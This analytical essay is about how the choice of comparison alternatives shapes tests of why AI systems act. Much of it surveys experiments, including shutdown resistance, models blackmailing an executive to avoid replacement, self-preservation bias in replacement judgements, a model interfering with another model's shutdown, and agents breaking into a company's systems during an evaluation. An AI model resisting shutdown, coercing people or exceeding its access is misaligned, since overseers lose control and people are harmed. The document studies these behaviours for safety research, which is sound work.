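| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task | 100% |

In the other 93% of runs, Gemini most often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or find out what was about to happen, so not all of those runs were resistance.

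Each useful pair of conditions changes a different consideration.

| Pair | What varies, and against what | What the difference supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning (7%), warning (84%) | An advance instruction to comply, against none | The model gives weight to instructions about shutdown | Whether it otherwise acts for the task or for survival |
| Warning (84%), priority (100%) | A ranking of the two instructions, against no ranking | Unclear priorities caused the remaining failures | Whether the ranking or another change in the prompt removed them |
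| Priority (100%), wiping (100%) | Permanent deletion, against an ordinary shutdown | No survival motive strong enough to defeat a clear order | Whether the threat matters when no clear order opposes it |
| No warning (7%), after the task (100%) | A shutdown that costs the model its task, against one that does not | The unfinished task drove the behaviour | Whether survival adds to the effect of an unfinished task |

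The second pair involves two changes, because the prompt that ranked the instructions also explained how to comply. The team added the explanation after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may have come from the explanation.

The third pair gives the weakest support for the conclusion people might draw from it. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but compliance was already at its maximum before the team added the threat. If the priority instruction made compliance 100,000 times as likely as resistance, and the threat of deletion cut those odds tenfold, the tester would still expect only 0.1 failures in 1,000 runs. Thorstad describes the message about wiping and replacement as giving the reason for the shutdown, and counts it as a clarification that eliminated the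 resistance, but no resistance remained when the team added that message.

Comparing the first condition with the last is more informative. Shutdown ends the model's operation in both, so a survival motive that could cause resistance on its own should do so in both, but Gemini complied every time once the task was done. However, the conditions also differ in that the model received an instruction to shut down in the last and a notice that its next step would trigger a shutdown in the first.

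The missing comparison is between an ordinary shutdown and permanent deletion with no overriding instruction. Palisade's researchers had run something close to it in earlier experiments, where they kept their milder instruction to allow the shutdown and added a warning that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again if it was shut down. With the warning, every model they tested resisted substantially more often. The researchers cautioned that the warning was unrealistic and that the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

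An outside researcher then added a very similar warning to a different prompt, which described the exercise as a graded task in which, after a shutdown notice, the model could earn points only by letting the shutdown happen. Resistance did not rise noticeably. The threat of deletion therefore seemed to matter when the instruction to comply was weak, but not when the prompt made compliance the goal. The two studies differed in the conditions they held fixed, which is one of the four places where alternatives enter a test.

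### Where the disagreement lies

Some of the dispute was about data. DeepMind's team found that clarifying the instructions removed the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, while Palisade found that it persisted in some models. To explain the difference, DeepMind's team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than its own prompts. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent check using Palisade's code and o4-mini, with 100 runs per condition. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's prompt and in none with DeepMind's. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same model and prompt, but a gap of that size is unsurprising with only 100 runs.

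The two results are therefore compatible, since some wordings eliminate the behaviour in some models and others leave much of it. DeepMind's team did not test its wording on Grok 4, the model that resisted most under Palisade's wording.

A difference in measures explains another apparent conflict. In its early tests, Palisade reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown, whereas DeepMind's team recorded 84% compliance in nearly the same condition. Palisade counted only successful interference, so it would not have counted a case where the model hesitated and then complied.

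The two groups do not disagree about the main motive. One of Palisade's authors later wrote that the behaviour comes largely from a drive to complete tasks and that Palisade had never claimed it came from a general wish to survive. He also said that he had discussed this with one of DeepMind's researchers and that they agreed.

A commenter on DeepMind's post objected to the question itself, arguing that a system that resists shutdown because it can't finish its task while switched off is doing exactly the kind of reasoning people worry about. Almost any goal supports the same reasoning, so a prompt that suppresses it in one environment fixes only one of many cases.

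The two sides are answering questions with different foils. DeepMind's team asked why the model resisted shutdown for the sake of the task rather than for its own survival, and its compliance after the task is good evidence on that question. The commenter asked why the model resisted rather than accepting that the task would go unfinished. It resisted because it treated staying on as a means to its goal, which is true whether or not it also valued survival for its own sake. Comparing its behavior during and after the task supports both answers.

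How far the result generalises is still disputed. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much safer than one the model carries from one situation to another, because a developer can write constraints into the prompt and say that they take priority. The commenter thought that a model would pose about the same risk if it worked out anew in each session that staying on was useful. To settle this, a tester would have to check whether models obey such constraints when the useful but unwanted action is something other than avoiding shutdown, which more runs of the maths problems would not show.

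Thorstad is more sceptical. He argues that the same experiments give little support to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe, because they involve a single task in which nobody comes to harm, and because resistance persisted mainly in Grok 4 once the prompt asked the models to allow shutdown. His point about generalising from one task is sound, but the lower rates in the other models are evidence only about cases where someone has thought to tell the model to allow shutdown.

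The models may also have taken the shutdown message to be part of the challenge. DeepMind's team used another model to classify Gemini's reasoning and found that it raised this possibility in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning. With a warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but the share rose to 89%. A model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may have no motive concerning a real shutdown. The Palisade author raised the related problem that a large enough search through prompts can elicit almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard the researchers searched. He said that Palisade had found resistance in roughly the second setup it tried, but that readers had no way of knowing this.

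### Threats to the model and threats to its goals

In the maths experiments, shutdown stops both the model and its work. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic used a scenario in which researchers can vary these two threats separately. A model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it with a system that has different priorities, and that the executive is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, argue against it or threaten to reveal the affair.

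*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that Lynch and colleagues tested sixteen models and found blackmail rates as high as 96%, and that Gomez later adapted the scenario for ten models. Together, the two studies provide evidence on three of the four possible combinations of threat and conflict.

| Model faces replacement | Its goals conflict with the company's | Reported result |
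|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blackmail in up to 96% of runs |
| Yes | No, because the replacement has the same goals | Models still resorted to blackmail |
| No imminent threat | No | Two of Gomez's ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, still produced coercive messages |

The remaining combination, a conflict of goals with no threat of replacement, would test whether the conflict is enough by itself.

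Hryszko argues from the second row that the models were protecting themselves, since an agent that cared only about its goals should not mind being replaced by a system that shares them. The result does show that blackmail does not require a conflict of goals. To show that the threat of replacement matters, however, a tester has to remove the threat and see whether the blackmail rate falls. Hryszko also counts the third row as support, on the ground that coercion begins when the system itself is under threat, but neither model in that row faced an imminent threat. For those two models, finding compromising information about an executive may have been enough.

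Hryszko's experiment kept the goals, instructions and constraints the same and changed only how the system prompt described the relationship between the model and its users. In 3,000 trials with four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro produced enough coercive outputs for a useful comparison, and the change reduced its rate from 41.5% to 19.0%. A test that varied only the threat would not have detected this influence.

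The available options also affect what the models do. In the scenario's emails, only the executive can stop the replacement, everyone else is in a meeting until the evening, and a colleague has already failed to change his mind. The model can still send a polite objection, but the emails imply that it will not work. When Gomez also gave the models a channel outside the company's control for raising concerns, the average blackmail rate across the ten models fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. Nearly all the blackmail therefore depended on the models having no better way to act on whatever motive they had for opposing the replacement.

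In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed nineteen studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. They found that the evidence came from a few studies or from narrow experimental settings.

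### Removing the statement but not the threat

A model in the blackmail scenario sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it wants to survive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such sentences affect what the model does. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. They then cut each chain off just before a given sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times per sentence.

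Deleting a sentence once often doesn't remove its idea from the chain of thought, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out, and called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after about one to four attempts.

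To measure the effect on the final decision, the researchers sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the replacement to explicit blackmail, and compared how often each occurred with and without the idea. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives a single number for how far one set of probabilities differs from another. If p(i) is the probability of category i without the idea and q(i) its probability with the idea, the divergence is

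Σ p(i) log[p(i) / q(i)],

where the sum runs over all the categories. It is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. It does not show the direction of the change, so a sentence that discouraged blackmail could score as highly as one that encouraged it.

Self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, if two outcomes were equally likely, raising the probability of one from 50% to 52% would give a divergence of about 0.0008, using natural logarithms, and raising it to 54% would give about 0.0032. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect.

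The reference value in this test is a chain of thought that never states a wish to survive. The emails announcing the replacement stay in the prompt, so the model still has the information that it is about to be wiped. The test shows that *writing* about survival makes little difference once the threat is in the prompt, but it doesn't measure how much difference the threat itself makes. Measuring that requires changing the emails so that the company keeps the model, and then sampling whole responses.

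In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They selected chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied them, one sentence at a time, into a prompt that had no hint. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had affected the reasoning throughout, although no sentence stated it. A threat of deletion could similarly influence which plans a model considers without producing a sentence mentioning the threat that a researcher could remove.

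Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether models act to preserve themselves. They reasonably suggest that the sentences are closer to after-the-fact rationalisations than to causes. This applies only to the sentences, and a model can have a motive without writing them.

### Swapping the model's role

Another way to isolate self-preservation is to keep the evidence the same and change the model's role in the decision. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 invented scenarios in which a company was deciding whether to replace one AI system with another. In every scenario, the newer system had a higher average score on standard benchmarks, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system already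 in use and once as its proposed replacement.

The researchers counted a case as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the old system when assigned the old system's role, but recommended the new system when assigned the new system's role. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning, and was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models.

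The researchers treat 0% as the ideal, but a model could score above zero by answering inconsistently. If its chance of recommending the new system is p in either role, the reversal that counts as self-preservation occurs with probability (1 − p) × p, which can be as high as 25%. Random variation alone could therefore produce the lower rates, but not those well above 25%. It would also produce the opposite reversal just as often, but Migliarini and colleagues say that the opposite reversal is extremely rare.

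A reversal may also occur because the system in use (the incumbent) is too reluctant to give way or because the candidate is too eager to take over, and only the first looks like self-preservation. To separate the two, the researchers added a neutral role in which the model compared two other systems. In the models with the highest reversal rates, the candidate's decisions mostly agreed with the neutral judge's and the incumbent's often did not, which suggests that the reversals came mainly from the incumbent's reluctance.

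But the result depends on how far apart the two systems are. Migliarini and colleagues found the most reversals when the gap was small. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the neutral judge mostly sided with the incumbent when the new system was only slightly better, perhaps because switching has costs. In those cases the candidate, not the incumbent, disagreed with the neutral judge, which a reluctance to be replaced cannot explain.

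They also changed the prompt for two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in reversals, direct version | Change in reversals, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the other system as a competitor | +4.8 points | +5.7 points |
| Describes the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one | −8.7 points | −16.5 points |
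| Asks the model to put the company's interests above its own | −28.2 points | −5.8 points |
| Tells the model to accept replacement | −44.5 points | −30.0 points |

A smaller effect when the successor is a continuation of the model fits a motive concerned with identity, but it also fits the simpler explanation that an update to an existing system sounds less disruptive than a switch to a new one. The reasoning version's baseline rate was 33.2%, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so its two smallest changes may be due to chance.

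A low rate also needs careful interpretation. In a separate test that used real benchmark results and each model's own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly every challenger, including models with lower scores. Its consistency may therefore reflect deference more than a careful weighing of the evidence. The researchers say that their measure captures choices but not the motives behind them. Since the prompt assigns the role, a model may also argue for whichever system it is playing because the role seems to require it.

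### Protecting another model

Another contrast removes the model's own survival from the situation. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) summarises a study by Potter and colleagues in which completing the assigned task would cause a different AI model to be shut down. None of the prompts told the seven tested models to protect it, but Gemini 3 Pro interfered with the shutdown in up to 95% of trials when the prompt presented the other model as trusted.

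Here a wish to finish the task would favour letting the shutdown happen, and the model's own survival is not at stake, so neither of the two leading explanations of Palisade's results accounts for this behaviour. Potter and colleagues define the behaviour by its outcome and do not claim that the models have social motives. Their result still matters for the earlier dispute, because whatever makes a model protect others could also contribute to its resistance when it faces shutdown itself.

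### Tests on models from 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2025. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software work and recorded the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or use a tool to check whether the request carried a valid signature from an authorised operator. With six wordings of the request, ten positions in each recording and 150 recordings, the seven models gave 63,000 responses in total.

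With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of responses, depending on the source of the recordings. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. The researchers had earlier run a version where the request arrived as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to check it. They also hid a request to stop in files or query results that the agent read while working, and the correct response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for one of the three sources, a set of command-line tasks.

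| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

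Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of responses when it could not tell who was asking, and in none when it could check. This pattern looks much more like doubt about the request than a wish to keep running. The last column supports this reading, since Fable 5 was also among the hardest to stop with a hidden request, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed one. A low failure rate can therefore mean either that a model respects its operator or that it stops for anyone. The two versions also differed in other ways, including the number of positions tested and a reminder in each request that the model could check the signature.

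Doubt about authority can't explain every failure. When the researchers used recordings of real developers at work, 60.8% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, writing that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On one benchmark, both failures and statements that the work was nearly done became more common towards the end of the recording.

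The wording that cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three sets of recordings. A drive to complete tasks would produce this result, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. But that wording also included a statement that the model's changes would go unused and, unlike the others, contained no order to stop. Without the signature check, a request on behalf of a human overseer produced the fewest failures instead.

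Biyani and colleagues had a separate model, Jev, assign each failure one stated reason from a list. On the command-line tasks, the agent described the request as suspicious in 38.6% of the failures, put the task first in 22.0% and gave no reason in 23.9%. Tests of Jev by Rajput and colleagues suggest that these percentages depend partly on the list. Biyani and colleagues say that the labels do not establish the agent's underlying motivation.

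None of the six wordings mentions permanent deletion or a replacement, so the experiment cannot show whether these newer systems would resist a threat to themselves. Biyani and colleagues add that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and that a model with goals acquired in training might behave differently.

### A scorer rather than the answers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a claim of the same form in August 2026 about an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR said the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

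To test that "rather than", researchers could rerun the evaluation in a sealed simulation and vary the two kinds of information separately.

| | Answers withheld | Answers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring rules withheld** | Both motives remain | Only the scorer is left to discover |
| **Scoring rules supplied** | Only the answers are left to discover | Neither is left to discover |

If METR is right, supplying the scoring rules should reduce break-in attempts much more than supplying the answers does. A test that supplied only the rules could not show this, even if the attempts stopped, because supplying the answers might have stopped them too. METR says "mainly", which is a claim about relative size, so the tester has to measure both reductions from the same starting point.

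Both kinds of information could also help the agents get a higher score. If the agents wanted that, it would be a shared reason, like Ana's health in the choice between cycling and running, so comparing the two reductions would not reveal it. To test for it, the researchers would need another version in which the score has no consequences for the agents. If the attempts then stopped even with both the rules and the answers withheld, the agents' interest in the scorer would have depended on the score.

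## Which alternatives to test against

A tester checking METR's claim about the Hugging Face break-in knows which foil to use because METR named it. Most questions about AI systems don't include a foil. If someone asks why an assistant recommended Alder, the tester has to choose one. It could be another available option, an option the system weighed, the alternative the asker had in mind, or whatever would normally have happened. The tester could also try to cover every option at once. Each of these approaches works in ordinary cases but fails in some harder ones.

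### Options on the menu and options weighed

One rule is to test only against the options the system was given. Anyone can check what those options were, and the system could have chosen any of them. The rule fails when whoever listed the options had already applied the consideration being tested. Suppose a firm lists only suppliers that pay it a commission, and also tells its assistant to favour suppliers that pay one. Deleting that instruction changes nothing, because every supplier on the list satisfies it. A tester who considered only the listed suppliers would conclude that the instruction had no influence, though it might decide the choice if someone added a supplier that pays no commission. The rule also gives little guidance when there is no list. An assistant that searches the web for suppliers could name thousands of companies, and a coding agent could run almost any command at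 each step.

Testing only against foils that the system weighed makes the set smaller. A tester could look for them in the chain of thought, ask the model which candidate it rejected, as Rastogi did, or take the runner-up from the model's probabilities. But some considerations keep options out of the comparison altogether. Suppose the instructions forbid suppliers outside the European Union, and Cedar, the cheapest, is outside it. An assistant that follows them may never mention Cedar. All the suppliers it weighs are inside the Union, so the instruction makes no difference to the choice among them, although it may be the only reason the assistant did not recommend Cedar.

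The runner-up has a different drawback. As the closest rival, it can make a tie-breaker such as the position of Ana's bicycle look decisive.

### What the asker had in mind

When someone asks "why Alder?", a helpful answer addresses the alternative they were thinking of. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people work out which alternative that is. They divided 200 participants into four groups and gave every group the same 15 short scenarios, made up of five stories in three versions each. In one version, Frank would like cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would help but opening the window would not. Sally then opens the window. One group of 51 people read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner meant. Of the other three groups, one judged what could happen next, before learning what Sally did, one judged which alternative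 was closest to what happened, and one judged what could have happened instead.

Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted the foils people chose, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people had expected beforehand. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that learning the outcome changes which alternatives seem likely. Before Sally acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something. Once she has opened the window, she seems to be the one who wants to cool the room, and the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The judgements before and after the outcome were closely correlated (0.86), which makes their effects hard to separate. Participants also chose among ready-made foils, so the study is weaker evidence of how people come up with one unaided.

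Language models were less consistent when Besch and Gerstenberg gave them the same task. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the average expected from random guessing among three options. The models' judgements about what could have happened instead also predicted their choices of foil poorly. Newer models may do better, but a user who asks an assistant to explain itself risks getting a good answer to a different question. The researchers advise users to state the foil.

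Software can also try to predict which alternative, or foil, a user has in mind. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes a system for homes and offices that run on rules, such as "if the room is above 25°C and someone is in it, turn on the fan". When a rule's effect puzzles a user, the software ranks the other rules by how likely the user was to expect them. The ranking takes into account how many conditions each rule shares with the one that fired, whether the user wrote it, how often it fires and how often the software has explained it before. The software then uses the top-ranked rule as the foil.

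In one of the researchers' examples, a second rule turns on the air conditioning if it is summer and the room is occupied and above 25°C. The two rules share two of three distinct conditions, so their similarity is 2/3. If the user expected the fan, the software would explain that the air conditioning came on instead because the room was hot and occupied and it was summer. But the conditions for the fan were met too, so the heat and the occupied room do not explain why the air conditioning came on rather than the fan, even though the explanation names the right foil.

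A test can be uninformative even when it uses the exact foil the asker had in mind, because the asker may not know enough to pick a revealing one. A customer who has never heard of the commissions might ask why the assistant recommended Alder rather than Birch, when both suppliers pay a commission. The commission does not explain that choice, so an accurate answer would leave it out. Someone investigating on the customer's behalf would want to add a supplier that pays no commission to the comparison.

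### What is normal or expected

In 1986, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski developed the idea that people explain an event by contrasting it with the normal case. On their account, people explain a derailment by citing a bent rail rather than the train's speed, because the train travels at that speed every day without derailing, but the rail is not normally bent.

Ann McGill argued in 1989 that people's choice of comparison can also explain why they account for their own behaviour differently from other people's. Someone explaining why they chose their degree subject may compare it with other subjects and talk about what it offers. When explaining a friend's choice, they may compare the friend with other people and talk about the friend's personality. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a later paper by Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips, who argue that people favour alternatives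 that conform to norms, so that an explanation concerns what should have happened.

"Normal" can mean either usual or proper, and these differ when a bad practice is common. Suppose most purchasing assistants in an industry favour suppliers that pay commissions. If a tester compares one of them with the usual assistant, the explanation will leave out the commission, because both favour those suppliers. The explanation will include the commission if the tester instead compares it with an assistant that serves its user. A tester who uses a normal case as the foil therefore has to say which norm it represents and defend it.

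### Every option at once

A tester could include every foil instead of choosing one, but they would need some limit on which foils count. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a precise rule for one type of system. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses among written plans according to its goals and beliefs.

In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen has poor coffee that is free to anyone with a staff card, which can be the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has decent free coffee, but Ann has to be there. The shop has good coffee, but it is expensive. Ann is out, a colleague's card is available and the agent has money. The agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full explanation contains six factors:

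- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. The other four do not distinguish between the cards.

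A valid foil is an action that the agent could have taken instead of the one it took. Searching every possible sequence of actions would be laborious, so Winikoff uses a test based on the structure of the plans. The two actions must lie on different branches of some choice, and each must be a possible first step on its branch. Taking a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop are valid foils for taking the agent's own card. Paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to go there first.

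When the asker doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's method drops a factor only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil, so the result combines the explanations for each foil. In the coffee example, this doesn't shorten the explanation. Applying Winikoff's definitions with the shop and Ann's office as the possible foils keeps all six factors, because each bears on the choice among the three places. The explanation of why the agent didn't go to the shop then includes Ann's absence.

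A union of the factors found for each foil includes the explanation the asker wanted. But adding a foil can only add factors, so with enough foils the union includes almost every factor. The union can also list a factor without showing that its role reverses from one foil to another, as the role of price did in the purchasing system.

Naming a foil can shorten an explanation considerably. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the median length of explanations with a named foil stayed about the same as the full explanations grew beyond ten factors. But a poorly chosen foil can remove what people want to know. In a study with 104 usable responses, people read about a robot that flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation said why the robot did this rather than throw the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the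 full explanation, and Winikoff suggests that they had not expected the robot to throw the pancake.

### A legal dispute over the comparator

Courts have to choose foils too, because someone who claims discrimination has to show how the employer would have treated a different person, whom lawyers call the comparator. The choice of comparator divided the judges in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). The county dismissed Gerald Bostock shortly after he joined a gay softball league. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which makes it unlawful to dismiss someone "because of" their sex. The Court considered his case with two others, one of which concerned a transgender woman. The employers did not dispute, for the purposes of the appeal, that they had dismissed the employees for being gay or transgender, but they argued that this was not dismissal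 because of sex.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six of the nine justices, applied a counterfactual test that directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If a man and a woman are both attracted to men and are otherwise identical in the employer's eyes, and the employer dismisses only the man, his sex made the difference. The employers replied that this comparison changes two things, because a woman attracted to men is heterosexual. To hold sexual orientation fixed, they argued, the court should compare Bostock with a woman attracted to women. They said his sex made no difference because the county would have dismissed her too.

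| Compared with a man attracted to men | Would the employer dismiss this person? | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman attracted to men | No | Sex, sexual orientation | Sex they are attracted to |
| Woman attracted to women | Yes | Sex, sex they are attracted to | Sexual orientation |
| Man attracted to women | No | Sex they are attracted to, sexual orientation | Sex |

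For people attracted to only one sex, any two of these three characteristics determine the third, so nobody can change just one. Each comparator changes two and keeps one the same. We therefore can't choose a comparator by changing one thing at a time until we decide which characteristics to treat as separate.

Gorsuch replied to the employers that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer who dismisses both gay men and lesbians has wronged both and cannot offset one wrong against the other. He added that sex need not be the only cause. If you open a window because it is hot inside and cool outside, both temperatures are causes, even though you would also have opened it if it were cold inside and warm outside. Finally, he considered an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. A woman who applies to be a mechanic would have got the job if she were a man.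 By the employers' reasoning, this comparison changes both her sex and her failure to conform to traditional roles, so the court should compare her with a man who applied to be a secretary. He would also have been refused, so the court would find no discrimination.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, writing that the majority's example "loads the dice" because the man and the woman attracted to men also differ in sexual orientation, which matters to an employer who objects to homosexuality. He added the other two employees in the table to the comparison and observed that the dismissed employees are all attracted to their own sex. He also argued that an employer could refuse to hire gay people without knowing any applicant's sex, so such a policy need not involve sex as a motive. Gorsuch answered with an application form that has a single box for anyone who is black or Catholic. An employer who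 rejects everyone who ticks it still discriminates, even without knowing which description applies. Alito replied that Title VII lists race and religion but not sexual orientation.

According to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v Clayton County*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a separate dissent that in ordinary speech, people would say the employers dismissed Bostock and another of the men "because they were gay, not because they were men". Gorsuch accepted that people talk this way but wrote that they pick the cause most relevant to their listener, while the legal question is only whether sex was one of the causes.

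The two sides agreed about what the employers would have done in every row of the table. Alito's four cases are good evidence about the simplest description of the employers' policy. The majority's comparison shows that changing Bostock's sex, but not the sex he was attracted to, would have changed the outcome. Both claims can be true, and which one matters under Title VII depends on what the statute means, which no further comparison would settle. The mechanic case does count against using the employers' comparator as a general rule, because an employer could excuse any rule based on sex by redefining the characteristic it objects to.

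A tester faces the same choice with a hiring model. Suppose the model rejects a man whose cover letter mentions his husband. Changing the applicant to a woman but keeping "husband" also changes the applicant's sexual orientation, while changing "husband" to "wife" as well preserves it. A tester who ran only the second version could report that the model ignores sex and miss that it rejects gay applicants. Running both versions, along with a third in which a man mentions his wife, would reveal the pattern.

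Characteristics such as race are even harder to change on their own. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) discuss the objection that a name is part of what makes up race socially. If an experimenter changes an applicant's race from Black to white but keeps the name Jamal or a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, those details take on a different meaning. Mossé and colleagues propose modelling race as a summary of many lower-level features and stating explicitly which ones count, so that changing race means changing those features. Someone must still make a moral judgement about the right comparison, but the model shows where they made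 it, so others can challenge it.

*Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) treats the comparator as a counterfactual version of the person complaining, so choosing a comparator becomes a problem in causal modelling. The tester has to decide whether to change only the protected characteristic or also whatever would have been different as a result, such as where the person went to school.

### Is there a fact about the system's reason?

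If the result depends this much on the comparison, someone might conclude that there is nothing to find out. Lipton calls the underlying observation the interest-relativity of explanation: the same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Whether a test identifies a consideration as the reason depends on the alternatives the tester chooses.
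2. Nothing about the system determines which alternatives are the right ones.
3. Therefore, there is no fact about what the system's reason was.

The failures of the rules above give the second premise some support. A defender of the menu rule could object that the menu is a fact about the system's situation, but that doesn't determine which alternatives to test against, because a firm could list only suppliers that pay commissions.

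The conclusion doesn't follow, though. Whether a town lies to the north depends on where you are, but Edinburgh is north of London wherever you are. In the same way, "speed was the reason" has no fixed truth value until we specify the alternatives, but the purchasing system switches from Alder to Birch when we delete speed and offer only those two suppliers. That is true whoever asks and whatever answer they hoped for. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that the system has no reason independent of any alternatives. If Lipton is right that the question is often too vague to answer without a foil, naming one may even create a fact where there was none.

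A sceptic may reply that the result of each comparison must come from something in the system that stays the same whichever comparison we make. This is true of the purchasing system, where the scores for price, speed and safety, together with the rule for choosing, determine every result. A language model may have nothing so simple, since adding an option can change how it treats the others. There may then be no short way to summarise its answers to different contrasts, but each answer would still show what the model does with a particular prompt.

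The reply works only if the contrast is complete. "Alder rather than something cheaper" leaves open how much cheaper, and the results may vary with the amount. The asker also has to make clear what kind of answer they want, which van Fraassen called the relevance relation. Here they want to know which changes to the prompt would change the choice. A long list of relative facts may disappoint someone who wants to hold a company responsible for its system's reason, because they still have to choose a contrast and argue that it is the one that matters for responsibility.

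### Foils that flatter

Because every properly stated contrast has a true answer, a tester can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose an instruction to favour suppliers that pay a commission adds 3 to each such supplier's logit. Alder, which pays a commission, has a logit of 5 without the instruction and 8 with it. The company wants to show that the instruction has no effect, and it can test Alder against any one of three rivals.

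| Rival | Pays a commission? | Rival's logit with and without the instruction | Alder's lead with the instruction | Alder's lead without it | Fall in Alder's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | Yes | 5 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Elm | No | 1 and 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fir | No | 6 and 6 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The assistant still favours Alder over Dogwood or Elm after the company deletes the instruction, but it switches when the rival is Fir. Measuring log-odds reveals the instruction's effect with Elm, even though Alder's probability barely moves (from 99.9% to 98.2%). It reveals no effect with Dogwood, because the instruction helps both suppliers equally. A better measure can therefore correct for a weak rival, but not for one that the instruction helps just as much.

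A critic of the company could cheat in the other direction by choosing a rival almost level with Alder, so that a trivial change to the prompt reverses the recommendation. Disagreement alone doesn't show that anyone has cheated, since the two sides in the shutdown dispute used different foils because they were asking different questions.

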